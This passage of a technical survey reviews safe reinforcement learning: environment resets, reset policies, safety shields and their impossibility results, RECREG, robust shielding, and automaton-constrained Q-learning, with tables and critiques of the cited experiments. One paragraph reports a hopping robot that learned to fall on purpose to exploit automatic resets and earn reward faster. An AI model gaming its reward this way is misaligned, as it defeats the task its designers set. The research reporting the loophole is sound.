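In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment. The experiment tested 200 random combinations of settings for each method and environment, with 10 million training steps per combination. On many environments, neither older method worked with any of its 200 combinations. The new method worked with at least some combinations on every environment, but it was also sensitive to its settings.

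In the second experiment, the older methods could reset the environment regularly and the new one still could not. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all three by hand until they produced optimal policies. The table gives the average training times over 5 runs, in seconds, for half of the environments:

| Environment | States in the product | New method, one endless run | Hahn's method, with resets | Bozkurt's method, with resets | Reset reward c |
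|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 | −1 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 | −1 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 | −150 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 | −2 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 | −1 |

The new method was fastest in three of the ten environments and tied in a fourth. It was slower than both older methods on the two largest products. The default reset reward of −1 was enough in eight environments, but one needed −150, which fits the theory that the threshold depends on the environment.

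The paper presents these results as evidence that average rewards suit endless tasks better than discounted rewards do, but the first experiment does not isolate that difference. Only the new method could reset its automaton, so the older methods may have failed only because they got stuck in traps. A fairer comparison would have given them the same reset action.

Automaton resets also cannot help if the environment itself has one-way transitions. Kazemi and colleagues relax the requirement slightly, allowing some states that the agent eventually leaves for good. But then a run that satisfies the task must still satisfy it after any finite beginning is removed. G F checkpoint meets this condition. F goal does not, because the agent might be able to reach the goal only in the states it leaves behind. A robot that can fall over but cannot stand up again satisfies neither version of the requirement.

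### Learning to undo

For such a robot, something has to reset the environment. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains the agent to do as much of the resetting as possible. The agent alternates between a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which learns from rewards for returning to a state like the starting one.

The agent also uses the reset policy to check forward actions. Before taking a forward action, it looks up the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. A person resets the environment only after the reset policy has failed N times in a row.

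The value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the agent trains 20 separate estimates and aborts if any is below the threshold. With a single estimate, the agent failed to learn to push a puck to a target with a robot arm.

In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On the puck task, the agent learned more slowly than one that was manually reset after every attempt, but it eventually earned as much reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned more reward. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut manual resets on the puck task by a further factor of 2.5, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

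Practising the return also helped with tasks that involved no danger, such as swinging a ball into a cup. Once an agent without a reset policy had caught the ball, it could earn the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it got no more practice at catching. The agent with a reset policy had to tip the ball out and start again, and only that agent learned to catch it.

These early results came from simulations with five runs per setting, and the reported figures are medians over the runs that solved the task. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can learn to avoid a state only after getting stuck at least once in that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

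Being able to return is also different from being safe. Handing over the medicine is irreversible, but it is the purpose of the trip. Conversely, a robot that carries medicine through the wet corridor and back has returned to its starting position and has still broken the rule. Early aborts therefore complement a safety automaton and cannot replace it. (Some shields use a similar recovery policy, with an explicit safety specification.)

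A more recent system avoids returning to the start. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm works at a table with eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks the state of the table now allows. The system then picks one at random, favouring those with the lowest recent success rates. Over five training runs, average success, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour session of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, 21 of them because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The approach depends on the reversible pairs, and Fang and colleagues note that it may not extend to tasks whose end states leave nothing useful to do next.

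### What resets contribute to learning

Besides repairing failures, environment resets return the agent to familiar states from which it can try something new, and current algorithms rely on this heavily. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four standard algorithms on five simulated robots without any resets. They then trained them again with random resets, at rates between one in 100 and one in 10,000 steps. They ran each setting ten times, for 3 million steps per run.

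With the best reset rate, the soft actor-critic algorithm's advantage over random behaviour grew by 1,384% for a swimming robot and 201% for a humanoid learning to stand up. Resets made almost no difference on a pushing task. Without resets, the humanoid trained with one algorithm lay in nearly the same position for long periods, although it was physically able to get up.

In the swimmer, by contrast, the angle of the front segment was recorded as a running total, so it drifted to −50 radians, far from any value the network had previously received. When Wan and colleagues converted the angle to the equivalent value between −π and π, three of the algorithms improved by 347% to 1,608% without any resets. In this case, resets had mostly been compensating for a badly chosen input.

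In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) found a loophole like the one that arises when automaton resets carry only a small penalty. They trained a one-legged hopping robot to maximise its average reward, with an automatic reset whenever it fell. The robot learned to dive forward, fall, get reset and dive again, because diving is faster than hopping. Removing a constant reward for staying upright and adding a penalty of 500 for each fall solved this. Wan and colleagues also found that a larger reset penalty led to fewer resets and sometimes increased the overall reward.

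Farrahi and Mahmood then removed the resets that happened at fixed times. Without them, a simulated arm that had to reach a series of targets failed to learn, or learned much more slowly, in most of 10 runs, often because it sat motionless or pressed against the limit of its joint. Making the agent's actions more random whenever its reward stopped improving restored performance. This also worked on a real robot arm, in a single run. Normalising the values inside the neural network also worked in simulation, but it repeatedly triggered the real arm's emergency stop.

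In small environments, resets seem to affect only the speed of learning. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) report in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* that random resets sped up learning in tabular tasks without changing the policy the agent finally reached, whereas changing the discount factor can change that policy. Resets at fixed intervals sped up learning more than random resets did, but only over a narrower range of reset rates.

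### When a collision does not end the run

Penalising a failure and resetting after it are separate decisions, although most training programs combine them. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated them for a simulated robot navigating around obstacles. Every collision still carried a penalty of 10, but the environment reset only after a set number of collisions. This let the robot retry a difficult passage instead of starting again somewhere else.

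With a limit of two collisions, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with a reset after every collision, averaged over 10 runs. Its final success rate in an unfamiliar environment was 80%, compared with 74% when it was reset after every collision. Any collision counted as a failure in these tests. A limit of 50 was worse than resetting immediately, probably because the training data filled up with near-identical collisions while the robot was stuck against a wall.

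If the environment never resets, the learner also has to decide how much future reward it loses in a collision. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studied this with a model racing car that crashes, reverses away from the wall under a fixed recovery program and drives on. Suppose the reward still to come after recovery is worth 26. A learner that treats the crash as the end of the run counts all 26 as lost, in addition to any penalty in the reward function, while one that treats recovery as instant counts none of it as lost. But recovery took 38 steps on average, and with γ = 0.99 a delay of that length reduces the value of the future reward by 26 × (1 − 0.99³⁸), or about 8.

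Honda and colleagues compared these treatments on a simulated track, with 5 training runs each. The test runs ended at the first collision or after 500 steps:

| How the learner treats a crash | Future reward lost, out of 26 | Average return | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the end of the run | 26 | 52.9 | 70% |
| As instantly repaired | 0 | 11.1 | 100% |
| As a delay of the actual length | 8 | 47.4 | 50% |
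| The same, with centred rewards | 8 | 139.7 | 3% |

The car drove recklessly when training treated recovery from a crash as instant. Training that ended the episode at the crash imposed the largest implicit penalty, but the car still crashed in most test runs. Honda and colleagues found that the network smoothed out the sudden drop in value just before a collision, so its estimates barely reflected the coming crash.

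Most of the improvement in the last row depends on centring the rewards, or subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each one, as Differential Q-learning does with r̄. Without centring, the car earned less reward with the correct delay than when crashes were treated as final, on this track and on two longer ones. Centring alone did not help either, because the car drove very slowly. On a real track, the car averaged 2.0 metres per second with the full method and 1.4 with the version that treats crashes as final, but each was trained only once.

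Whether the learner should count the reward that follows a crash depends on whether the specification treats the crash as final. The same is true for the medicine robot after a violation.

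## How can violations be prevented while the agent is learning?

An agent that learns only from penalties and resets has to break a rule before it can learn to keep it. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces any that are too risky. This can prevent violations from the first step of training, but only if the designer knows enough about the environment to recognise risky actions in advance.

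### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2018, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A classical shield combines the safety automaton, which recognises bad prefixes, with a model of the environment. The model must include every transition that can occur, but it needs no exact probabilities and can leave out anything that has no bearing on the rule. The calculation runs on the product of the two:

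1. Start with all pairs of environment and automaton states except the violation pairs.
2. In each remaining pair, delete every action that could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Remove any pair that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From any remaining pair, the agent can avoid a violation forever by taking only the remaining actions, which keep it within those pairs. The removal must be repeated because some states are irrecoverable, meaning the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. A shield that blocked only the action that breaks the rule would let the agent enter these states.

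There are two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it isn't permitted. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), a post-shield works with any learning algorithm but can bias what the agent learns, because the action the agent chose is not always the one that produced the result. A pre-shield avoids this bias but needs an algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions.

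If the model and the labels are correct and the agent starts in a surviving pair, it never breaks the rule, even during training and whatever the learning algorithm. The shield is maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a policy that is certain to obey the rule.

Control engineers have used the same idea, called supervisory control, since the 1980s. The designer lists forbidden sequences of events, and a supervisor prevents them by disabling events. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, so it has to act before an uncontrollable event could complete a forbidden sequence. In a shield, the agent's actions are the controllable events and their random outcomes are the uncontrollable ones.

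### Why a small risk is harder to allow than none

The classical shield blocks an action even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an irrecoverable state. Suppose the door to the dry corridor occasionally locks behind the medicine robot in the pharmacy, which leaves the robot in such a state. The calculation removes that state and then deletes the action of entering the pharmacy, because that action could lead there. As a result, the robot never breaks the rule, but it also can't deliver any medicine, even if the door rarely locks.

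A designer might therefore prefer to limit the probability of a violation. In 2020, Jansen and colleagues proposed a shield that blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action available in the same state by more than a chosen factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show with a small example that such a shield can still let the probability of a violation over a whole run exceed the limit.

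In their example, which can be told as a story about a robot, there are three wet patches in a row. Crossing any of them causes a violation with probability 0.1. The robot can walk around the first two but has to cross the third, and the limit on the total risk is 0.2. (The paper's introduction gives a limit of 0.1, but a single avoidable crossing would already exceed that, and a later example uses 0.2.)

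| What the robot does | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Walks around both avoidable patches | 0.1 |
| Crosses one of them | 0.19 |
| Crosses both of them | 0.271 |

Crossing the first patch raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. For a robot that reaches the second patch, crossing it also raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A shield that uses only the current state and permits the first crossing therefore also permits the second, which brings the total risk to 0.271. Whether the second crossing is acceptable depends on what the robot did at the first patch, so the shield needs memory.

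The excess grows with the length of the run because the small risks at each step add up, as they did over the medicine robot's 100 trips.

### The impossibility theorem

Adding memory to a shield is not enough to restore both properties of the classical shield. A shield is safe if every policy stays within the limit once the shield has corrected it, and maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that is already within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both properties.

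The proof needs only five states. A fair coin sends the agent into a left room or a right room. Each room has a careful action, which is harmless, and a reckless action, which is certain to cause a violation. The limit is 0.5. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reckless | Careful | 0.5 |
| B | Careful | Reckless | 0.5 |
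| C | Reckless | Reckless | 1 |

A maximally permissive shield must not interfere with A or B, so it has to permit the reckless action in the left room for A and in the right room for B. It therefore never interferes with C, even though C exceeds the limit. A shield that blocks C in the left room also blocks A, and one that blocks C in the right room also blocks B.

A shield observes only one run, but a probability describes all the runs a policy could produce. In the left room, A and C have behaved identically so far and differ only in what they would have done in the other room. For other limits, Heck and colleagues add a random step before the coin toss. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, the agent could fail outright with probability 0.05 and reach the coin toss with probability 0.1, so the total probability of failure stays within 0.1 exactly when the risk at the coin toss is at most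 0.5.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and incrementally built shields

A shield cannot observe the other branches, so it has to rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues define one shield for each extreme assumption.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent took the safest actions on every branch it did not enter. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. At the wet patches, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first patch uses 0.09, so the shield allows it. Crossing the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield works well here, but in the coin-toss example it permits the reckless action in both rooms, because each uses exactly the allowance of 0.5. It never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it does not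 guarantee that other policies stay within it.

The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the risk limit from the first step. It calculates the risk of each action as if the agent took the most dangerous actions everywhere else, so the agent may take a risky action only after being careful earlier. At the wet patches, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, which the robot must reduce by 0.071 to meet the limit. Walking around the first patch reduces the risk by 0.081, so the robot may then cross the second. It may never cross the first, even if it intends to walk around the second. In the coin-toss example, the shield blocks both reckless actions.

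A third kind of shield starts as strict as the classical one and adds permissions one at a time. Each candidate permission consists of a history and a choice that some agent proposed after it. The program adds the permission, calculates the highest violation probability that any permitted policy could now reach, and keeps the permission only if that probability is within the limit. In the coin-toss example, it accepts whichever reckless action comes first and rejects the other. A useless permission added early can therefore prevent a useful one from being added later. As the program works through more candidates, the shield approaches one that cannot permit anything more without becoming unsafe.

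The candidates can come from a log file or from the agent's own training. In the second case, the shield blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode onwards. The delay is essential because a shield that could permit new choices immediately would permit the reckless action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 1. With the delay, the guarantee holds in every episode, including the first, and training only makes the shield less restrictive.

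Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four environments with three agents and three limits each. The table shows the results for a limit of 0.2 and an agent that had learned to maximise reward without considering safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The step-by-step shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield that allows a fixed amount of extra risk per action.

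| Environment | No shield | Classical | Step by step | Built during use | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone, small map | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, large map | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

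The classical shield blocked 98% of the agent's actions in the corridor, although that agent stayed within the limit without a shield. The step-by-step shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the incrementally built shields, but a designer could not have relied on this in advance. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the step-by-step one.

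The incrementally built shields needed tens of thousands of candidates to become permissive, and on the small drone map they were still improving after 40,000. They also require the exact transition probabilities. The agents in these tests were fixed, so the results do not show how well an agent learns with such a shield.

### A backup policy and a budget for each step

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, limits the total risk by dividing the allowed amount among the steps. The agent learns a task policy that maximises reward and, at the same time, a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below the risk allowed for that step, the agent takes the proposed action.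 Otherwise it takes the action chosen by the backup policy.

The step budgets must sum to the total risk the designer accepts. A total of 0.05 over 1,000 steps allows 0.00005 per step. For an endless run with total ε, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a budget of 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) for step t, counting from 0. With ε = 0.05, this gives about 0.03 for the first step and 0.000003 for the hundredth, so the agent can take almost no risk later on.

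Their Theorem 1 states that the total risk then stays below ε if the backup policy, followed from the start, has a risk below ε. This condition is slightly too weak. Suppose that ε is 0.05 and the run has two steps with budgets of 0.025 each. At the first step, every action fails with probability 0.04, so the backup policy has to act. At the second step, the backup policy has a harmless action, but the task policy proposes one that fails with probability 0.024, which is within the budget. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024, or about 0.063. The proof omits the risk incurred while the backup policy is in control. The theorem holds if the designer subtracts the backup policy's risk from ε before dividing up the rest, and it needs no correction if that risk is zero.

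RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they estimate the risk of a proposed action:

| Mode | What the designer must supply | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | A number of steps H within which any excessive risk shows up | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | The same H | Only in the limit of endless training |

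Only the exact mode is guaranteed to prevent violations while the agent is learning. The model-based mode needs on the order of (H/ε′)²|S| log(|S||A|/δ) visits to each state and action, where ε′ is an error smaller than the step budget and δ is the permitted failure probability. If H is 10 and the step budget is 0.00005, (H/ε′)² alone is over 40 billion. The model-free mode learns the risk directly from experience, and its proof assumes that the agent tries every action, including the unsafe ones, infinitely often in every state. Both of these modes also have to learn the backup policy, so early in training there may be no safe policy to fall back on.

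When the program rejects an action, RECREG records that action's value for the task policy as zero. Recovery RL, an earlier method, instead credits the rejected action with whatever happened after the backup policy took over, so the task policy may keep proposing the same dangerous action. Recording zero works only if no reward is negative, because otherwise a rejected action could be valued above a permitted one.

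Goodall and Belardinelli tested the modes on small environments, with 10 runs each. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, next to the share that the designer required:

| Environment | Required | No shield | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
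| Colour bomb, with a deadline | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 |

The exact mode met the requirement in every environment, allowing for sampling error. In Mini Pac-Man, the largest environment, the model-free mode fell well short of the requirement. The model-based mode came close to meeting it but earned a reward of only 0.063 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.995 for the exact mode. For the colour bomb task, an appendix lists the requirement as 0.975, which the model-free mode would have met.

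These figures cover only the last 100 training episodes. They measure how safe the agents became, but not how many violations occurred throughout training, where the three modes should differ most. The experiments also allocated risk more loosely than Theorem 1 allows. Equal step budgets proved too restrictive, so the program subtracted only each step's immediate risk and carried the rest of the budget forward. Successive step budgets can then add up to far more than ε.

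For video games and robots with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an existing method that learns to predict what the agent will see next. Before each action, the program simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps, and the backup policy takes over if more than about 1% of them contain a violation. Adding up this 1% over every step of an episode gives about 10 in Safety Gym, where episodes last 1,000 steps, and up to about 270 in Seaquest, where they last up to 27,000. A bound on a probability is informative only below 1, so Theorem 1 gives no useful guarantee for this version, and its safety depends on how accurate the learned predictions are.

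The shield still reduced violations in tests with 5 runs per setting. In three Safety Gym tasks, the violation rate fell by 89% to 96% compared with plain DreamerV3, while the reward fell by 22% to 62%. In Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Violations of this rule fell by 86%, and the score rose slightly. Violations of the rule about oxygen, divers and hits fell by only 16%, probably because an agent that plays well mostly obeys that rule anyway. An earlier shield by the same researchers, also based on simulated futures, had similar violation rates in all these tests.

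### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly may be able to estimate them from a simulator or old data. Treating the estimates as exact is dangerous, because a rare accident may be missing from the data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an interval for each probability and build a shield that keeps the agent within the limit even for the worst combination of values in those intervals.

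Their shield also avoids the dilemma in the coin-toss example, because the agent has to declare its intentions. It starts with a violation budget equal to the total permitted risk. With each action, it also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the assignment under two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, for the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no higher than the current budget.
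- Each new budget is at least as high as the lowest risk the agent can guarantee from that state.

In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with 0.5. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, and then be reckless only in the first, but it cannot assign 1 to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts is safe and that, apart from a small numerical error, no safe policy it excludes would earn more than the best one it accepts. This does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that must evaluate an agent without information about what it would have done elsewhere.

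The extra decisions make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode of RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier shield of this type for known probabilities. ProbShield earned less reward than RECREG in all four environments, for example 19.0 against 26.3 in the colour bomb task.

With robust shielding, the guarantee holds from the first step of reinforcement learning, with 95% confidence in the experiments. But before that step, the program has to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which requires a simulator or existing data. The designer also has to know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability any of them can have, as with the guarantees for learning from observed transitions.

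Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a colour bomb task and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Their shields met the safety requirement throughout. With few samples the agents earned less reward, because wide intervals make the worst case very bad, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man no shield was possible with the smallest samples. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the requirement with small and medium samples. The measurements are weaker evidence of safety than the proof, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and an agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation.

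### Violations with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer recorded violations throughout training, so their study is the most direct test of whether shields prevent them. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and added slippery tiles and hostile characters. Their software translates each grid into a formal model and calculates the risk of every action before training begins. The model therefore matches the environment exactly, which a designer could not expect with a real robot.

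In the first environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each tile. It trained five times without a shield and five times with each of two shields, which permitted a risk of 0.01 and 0.001 per action. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early and touched the lava only a few times. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training.

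The few violations that occurred with shields are consistent with the guarantee, which applies to each action separately. Heck and colleagues criticise this kind of per-action threshold, since small risks add up over a run and over thousands of training episodes. The shield also permits the least risky action when no action in a state meets the threshold.

In the second environment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. Here the shield permitted no risk, even if the opponent always made the worst possible move for the agent. Because the risk limit for each action was zero, the same limit held for the whole run. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low throughout training. In this case the shield also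 helped with the task, because the agent did not have to discover by trial and error how to stay out of reach.

### Deadlines as well as hazards

A shield can also make an agent meet deadlines, since a missed deadline is a violation with a bad prefix. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) applies this to robots that have to visit a charger at regular intervals while they learn another task. The shield compares the time left with the longest time the trip could take, and corrects the robot's movement when there is no time to spare.

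For example, suppose a robot can move at 1 metre per second, wind can slow it by up to 0.2 metres per second, and the charger is 40 metres away on a vehicle that moves at up to 0.1 metres per second. In the T seconds left, the charger could move to 40 + 0.1T metres away, and the robot will cover at least 0.8T metres if it heads for the charger. The robot can therefore explore freely until about 57 seconds remain, when it has to set off.

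Yüksel and colleagues designed the method so that the robot meets its deadlines in every episode, including the first. The designer doesn't need a full model of the environment, but must have correct limits on the speed of the robot, the disturbance and the charger. The calculation also assumes the robot can immediately move in any direction, so a vehicle that has to turn first would need a larger margin.

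## Do these methods work with neural networks and continuous control?

Most guarantees for automaton-based learners assume that the learner can list the environment's states and store a separate number for each one in a table. The state of a robot arm consists of joint angles and speeds, which vary continuously, so the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state. Learners in such environments replace the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs value estimates or actions. The network can handle states it has never encountered because each update also changes its estimates for similar states. But this means that correcting the estimate for one state can introduce an error in another, so the convergence proofs for tables no longer apply.

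Adding an automaton is still easy, because the network can take the automaton's state q as an extra input. But a program can no longer compute end components, so it cannot base rewards on a list of plans. The general reward machine of Le and colleagues records every observed transition. Nearly every transition of a robot arm is new, so the record would keep growing without ever containing a closed loop. No plan would be added to the list, so the agent would never receive a reward.

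Rewards also become harder to find. Suppose random movements take a robot to its next goal in one attempt in 100. If the automaton gives a reward only after three goals in a row, about one attempt in a million earns a reward. A common remedy is hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. If a robot aims for the point (5, 5) and ends up at (3, 4), the learner stores the run a second time as if (3, 4) had been the goal. The network receives the goal as an input, so it gradually learns to reach points in general.

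Hindsight replay needs a goal that the learner can replace. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do It for HER* that an ordinary label such as "at the box" is only true or false, so it contains no values to replace. They write tasks as formulas over measurements, so "at the box" becomes (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², and the learner can substitute other values for x₀ and y₀. In their continuous-control tests, adding hindsight replay to counterfactual experiences worked better than using those experiences alone. Their logic covers only tasks that end.

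### Goals and safety rules for each automaton state

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, combine hindsight replay with a separate estimate of safety. Their method, ACQL, translates the specification into a deterministic Büchi automaton and sorts the transitions out of each state q into two groups:

- Some transitions lead to states from which the automaton can never accept. The agent must avoid their labels while the automaton is in q, which gives the safety condition S(q).
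- The other transitions make progress. Their labels give the list of goals G(q).

For the medicine robot, the goal in the empty-handed state is to reach the pharmacy, and there is no safety condition. In the carrying state, the goal is to reach the ward, and the safety condition is to stay out of the wet corridor. The safety condition therefore applies only while the robot is carrying the medicine.

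The network receives the environment's state, the current goals and the automaton's state q. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in an accepting automaton state. Hindsight replay adds successful examples by replacing the goals in past experience.

A second network estimates safety. ACQL takes its specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL in which the basic facts are inequalities such as "the distance to the wall is more than 0.2". Each inequality has a robustness score, which measures how far it is from becoming false and is negative once it is false. The safety network predicts the lowest score that S(q) will have during the rest of the run. If the scores are 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, their minimum is −0.1, which reveals the violation, although their average is positive. The learning target for the safety estimate is

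γ_c · min(c, next estimate) + (1 − γ_c) · c,

where c is the current score and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those with a safety estimate above a limit, normally 0.

Because the estimate accounts for later automaton states, it can also identify irrecoverable states in advance. If the pharmacy door locks behind the robot, the safety estimate for entering the pharmacy should be negative, even though no rule applies yet.

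However, a limit of 0 rules out violations only if the outcome is certain, because the condition limits the expected value of the lowest score, not the probability of a violation. If an action keeps the robot 0.5 clear of a hazard nine times in ten and otherwise takes it 0.5 inside, the expected lowest score is 0.4, so the agent may take the action.

ACQL handles the formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, which Manganaris and colleagues call the recurrence class. This class includes F goal, G ¬hazard, ¬hazard U goal and G F checkpoint, but not F G bay, so ACQL cannot train a robot to eventually stay in its charging bay forever.

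Manganaris and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the optimal ones if the environment has finitely many states and actions. The proof requires the safety estimate to change fastest, the reward estimate more slowly, and γ_c slowest. It does not cover the neural networks and continuous states in their experiments.

### What Automaton Constrained Q-Learning achieved

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two older methods on three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The Logical Options Framework trains a separate policy for each goal, with a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step, and then plans the order of the goals. The other method, a reward machine with counterfactual experiences and shaping rewards, ends the run at a violation. Each method trained five times for 5 million steps, except that the options framework had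 5 million steps for each of its policies.

The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded, in the order ACQL / options framework / reward machine:

| Task | Point | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 84 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 99 / 0 | 99 / 91 / 1 |
| Reach both goals in any order | 99 / 100 / 61 | 93 / 93 / 0 | 99 / 76 / 3 |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a hazard | 100 / 0 / 4 | 95 / 15 / 3 | 85 / 9 / 4 |
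| Avoid a hazard until goal 1, then reach goal 2 | 60 / 0 / 3 | 98 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 0 / 0 |
| Visit both goals repeatedly and always avoid a hazard | 63 / 0 / 0 | 83 / 0 / 0 | 78 / 0 / 0 |

With the point and the quadcopter, the options framework did about as well as ACQL on the two tasks without hazards. The large differences are on the tasks with a hazard, where neither the penalty nor ending the run was enough. In the last row, a run counted as a success if it stayed safe for 1,000 steps and completed the loop once, which is much less than the formula requires.

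ACQL was also less reliable than its averages suggest. The point agent's success rate averaged 60%, but the reported spread between training runs is so wide that three of the five runs must have succeeded every time and the other two never. The success rates also don't distinguish episodes with violations from those that were safe but too slow.

Two further tests show which parts of the method matter. Without hindsight replay, average success on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. That is well below the options framework's average of about 48% on the same tasks, so ACQL's lead depends on the replay. Replacing the lowest score with a discounted sum of costs reduced success on tasks with hazards from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. (The main results give an average of 87.5% for these tasks, a difference that the paper does not explain.)

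Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move a UR5e robot arm inside a storage cabinet. The arm had to reach three points in order without touching the wall or the table. They trained the policy in a simulation with exactly the same geometry as the cabinet, and it chose among six directions of movement. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, although a policy that failed one time in ten would still have an 18% chance of succeeding in all 16. The researchers then ran it successfully on the real arm, but they don't report the number of trials or the success rate.

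### One policy for specifications it has never seen

ACQL has to train again for each new specification. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, instead train one policy that can follow new formulas without further training. It works in four steps:

1. The program translates the new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. From the current automaton state, it finds all paths that lead to a loop through an accepting state.
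3. It converts each path into a sequence of pairs. Each pair contains the labels that advance the automaton along the path and the labels that would take it elsewhere.
4. A value network estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence, and the policy follows the best one until the automaton changes state.

For the medicine robot, the sequence is "reach the pharmacy", then "reach the ward and avoid the wet corridor". For an endless task, the program repeats the loop a fixed number of times. The method treats a jump in the automaton as an extra action, so it also covers F G bay.

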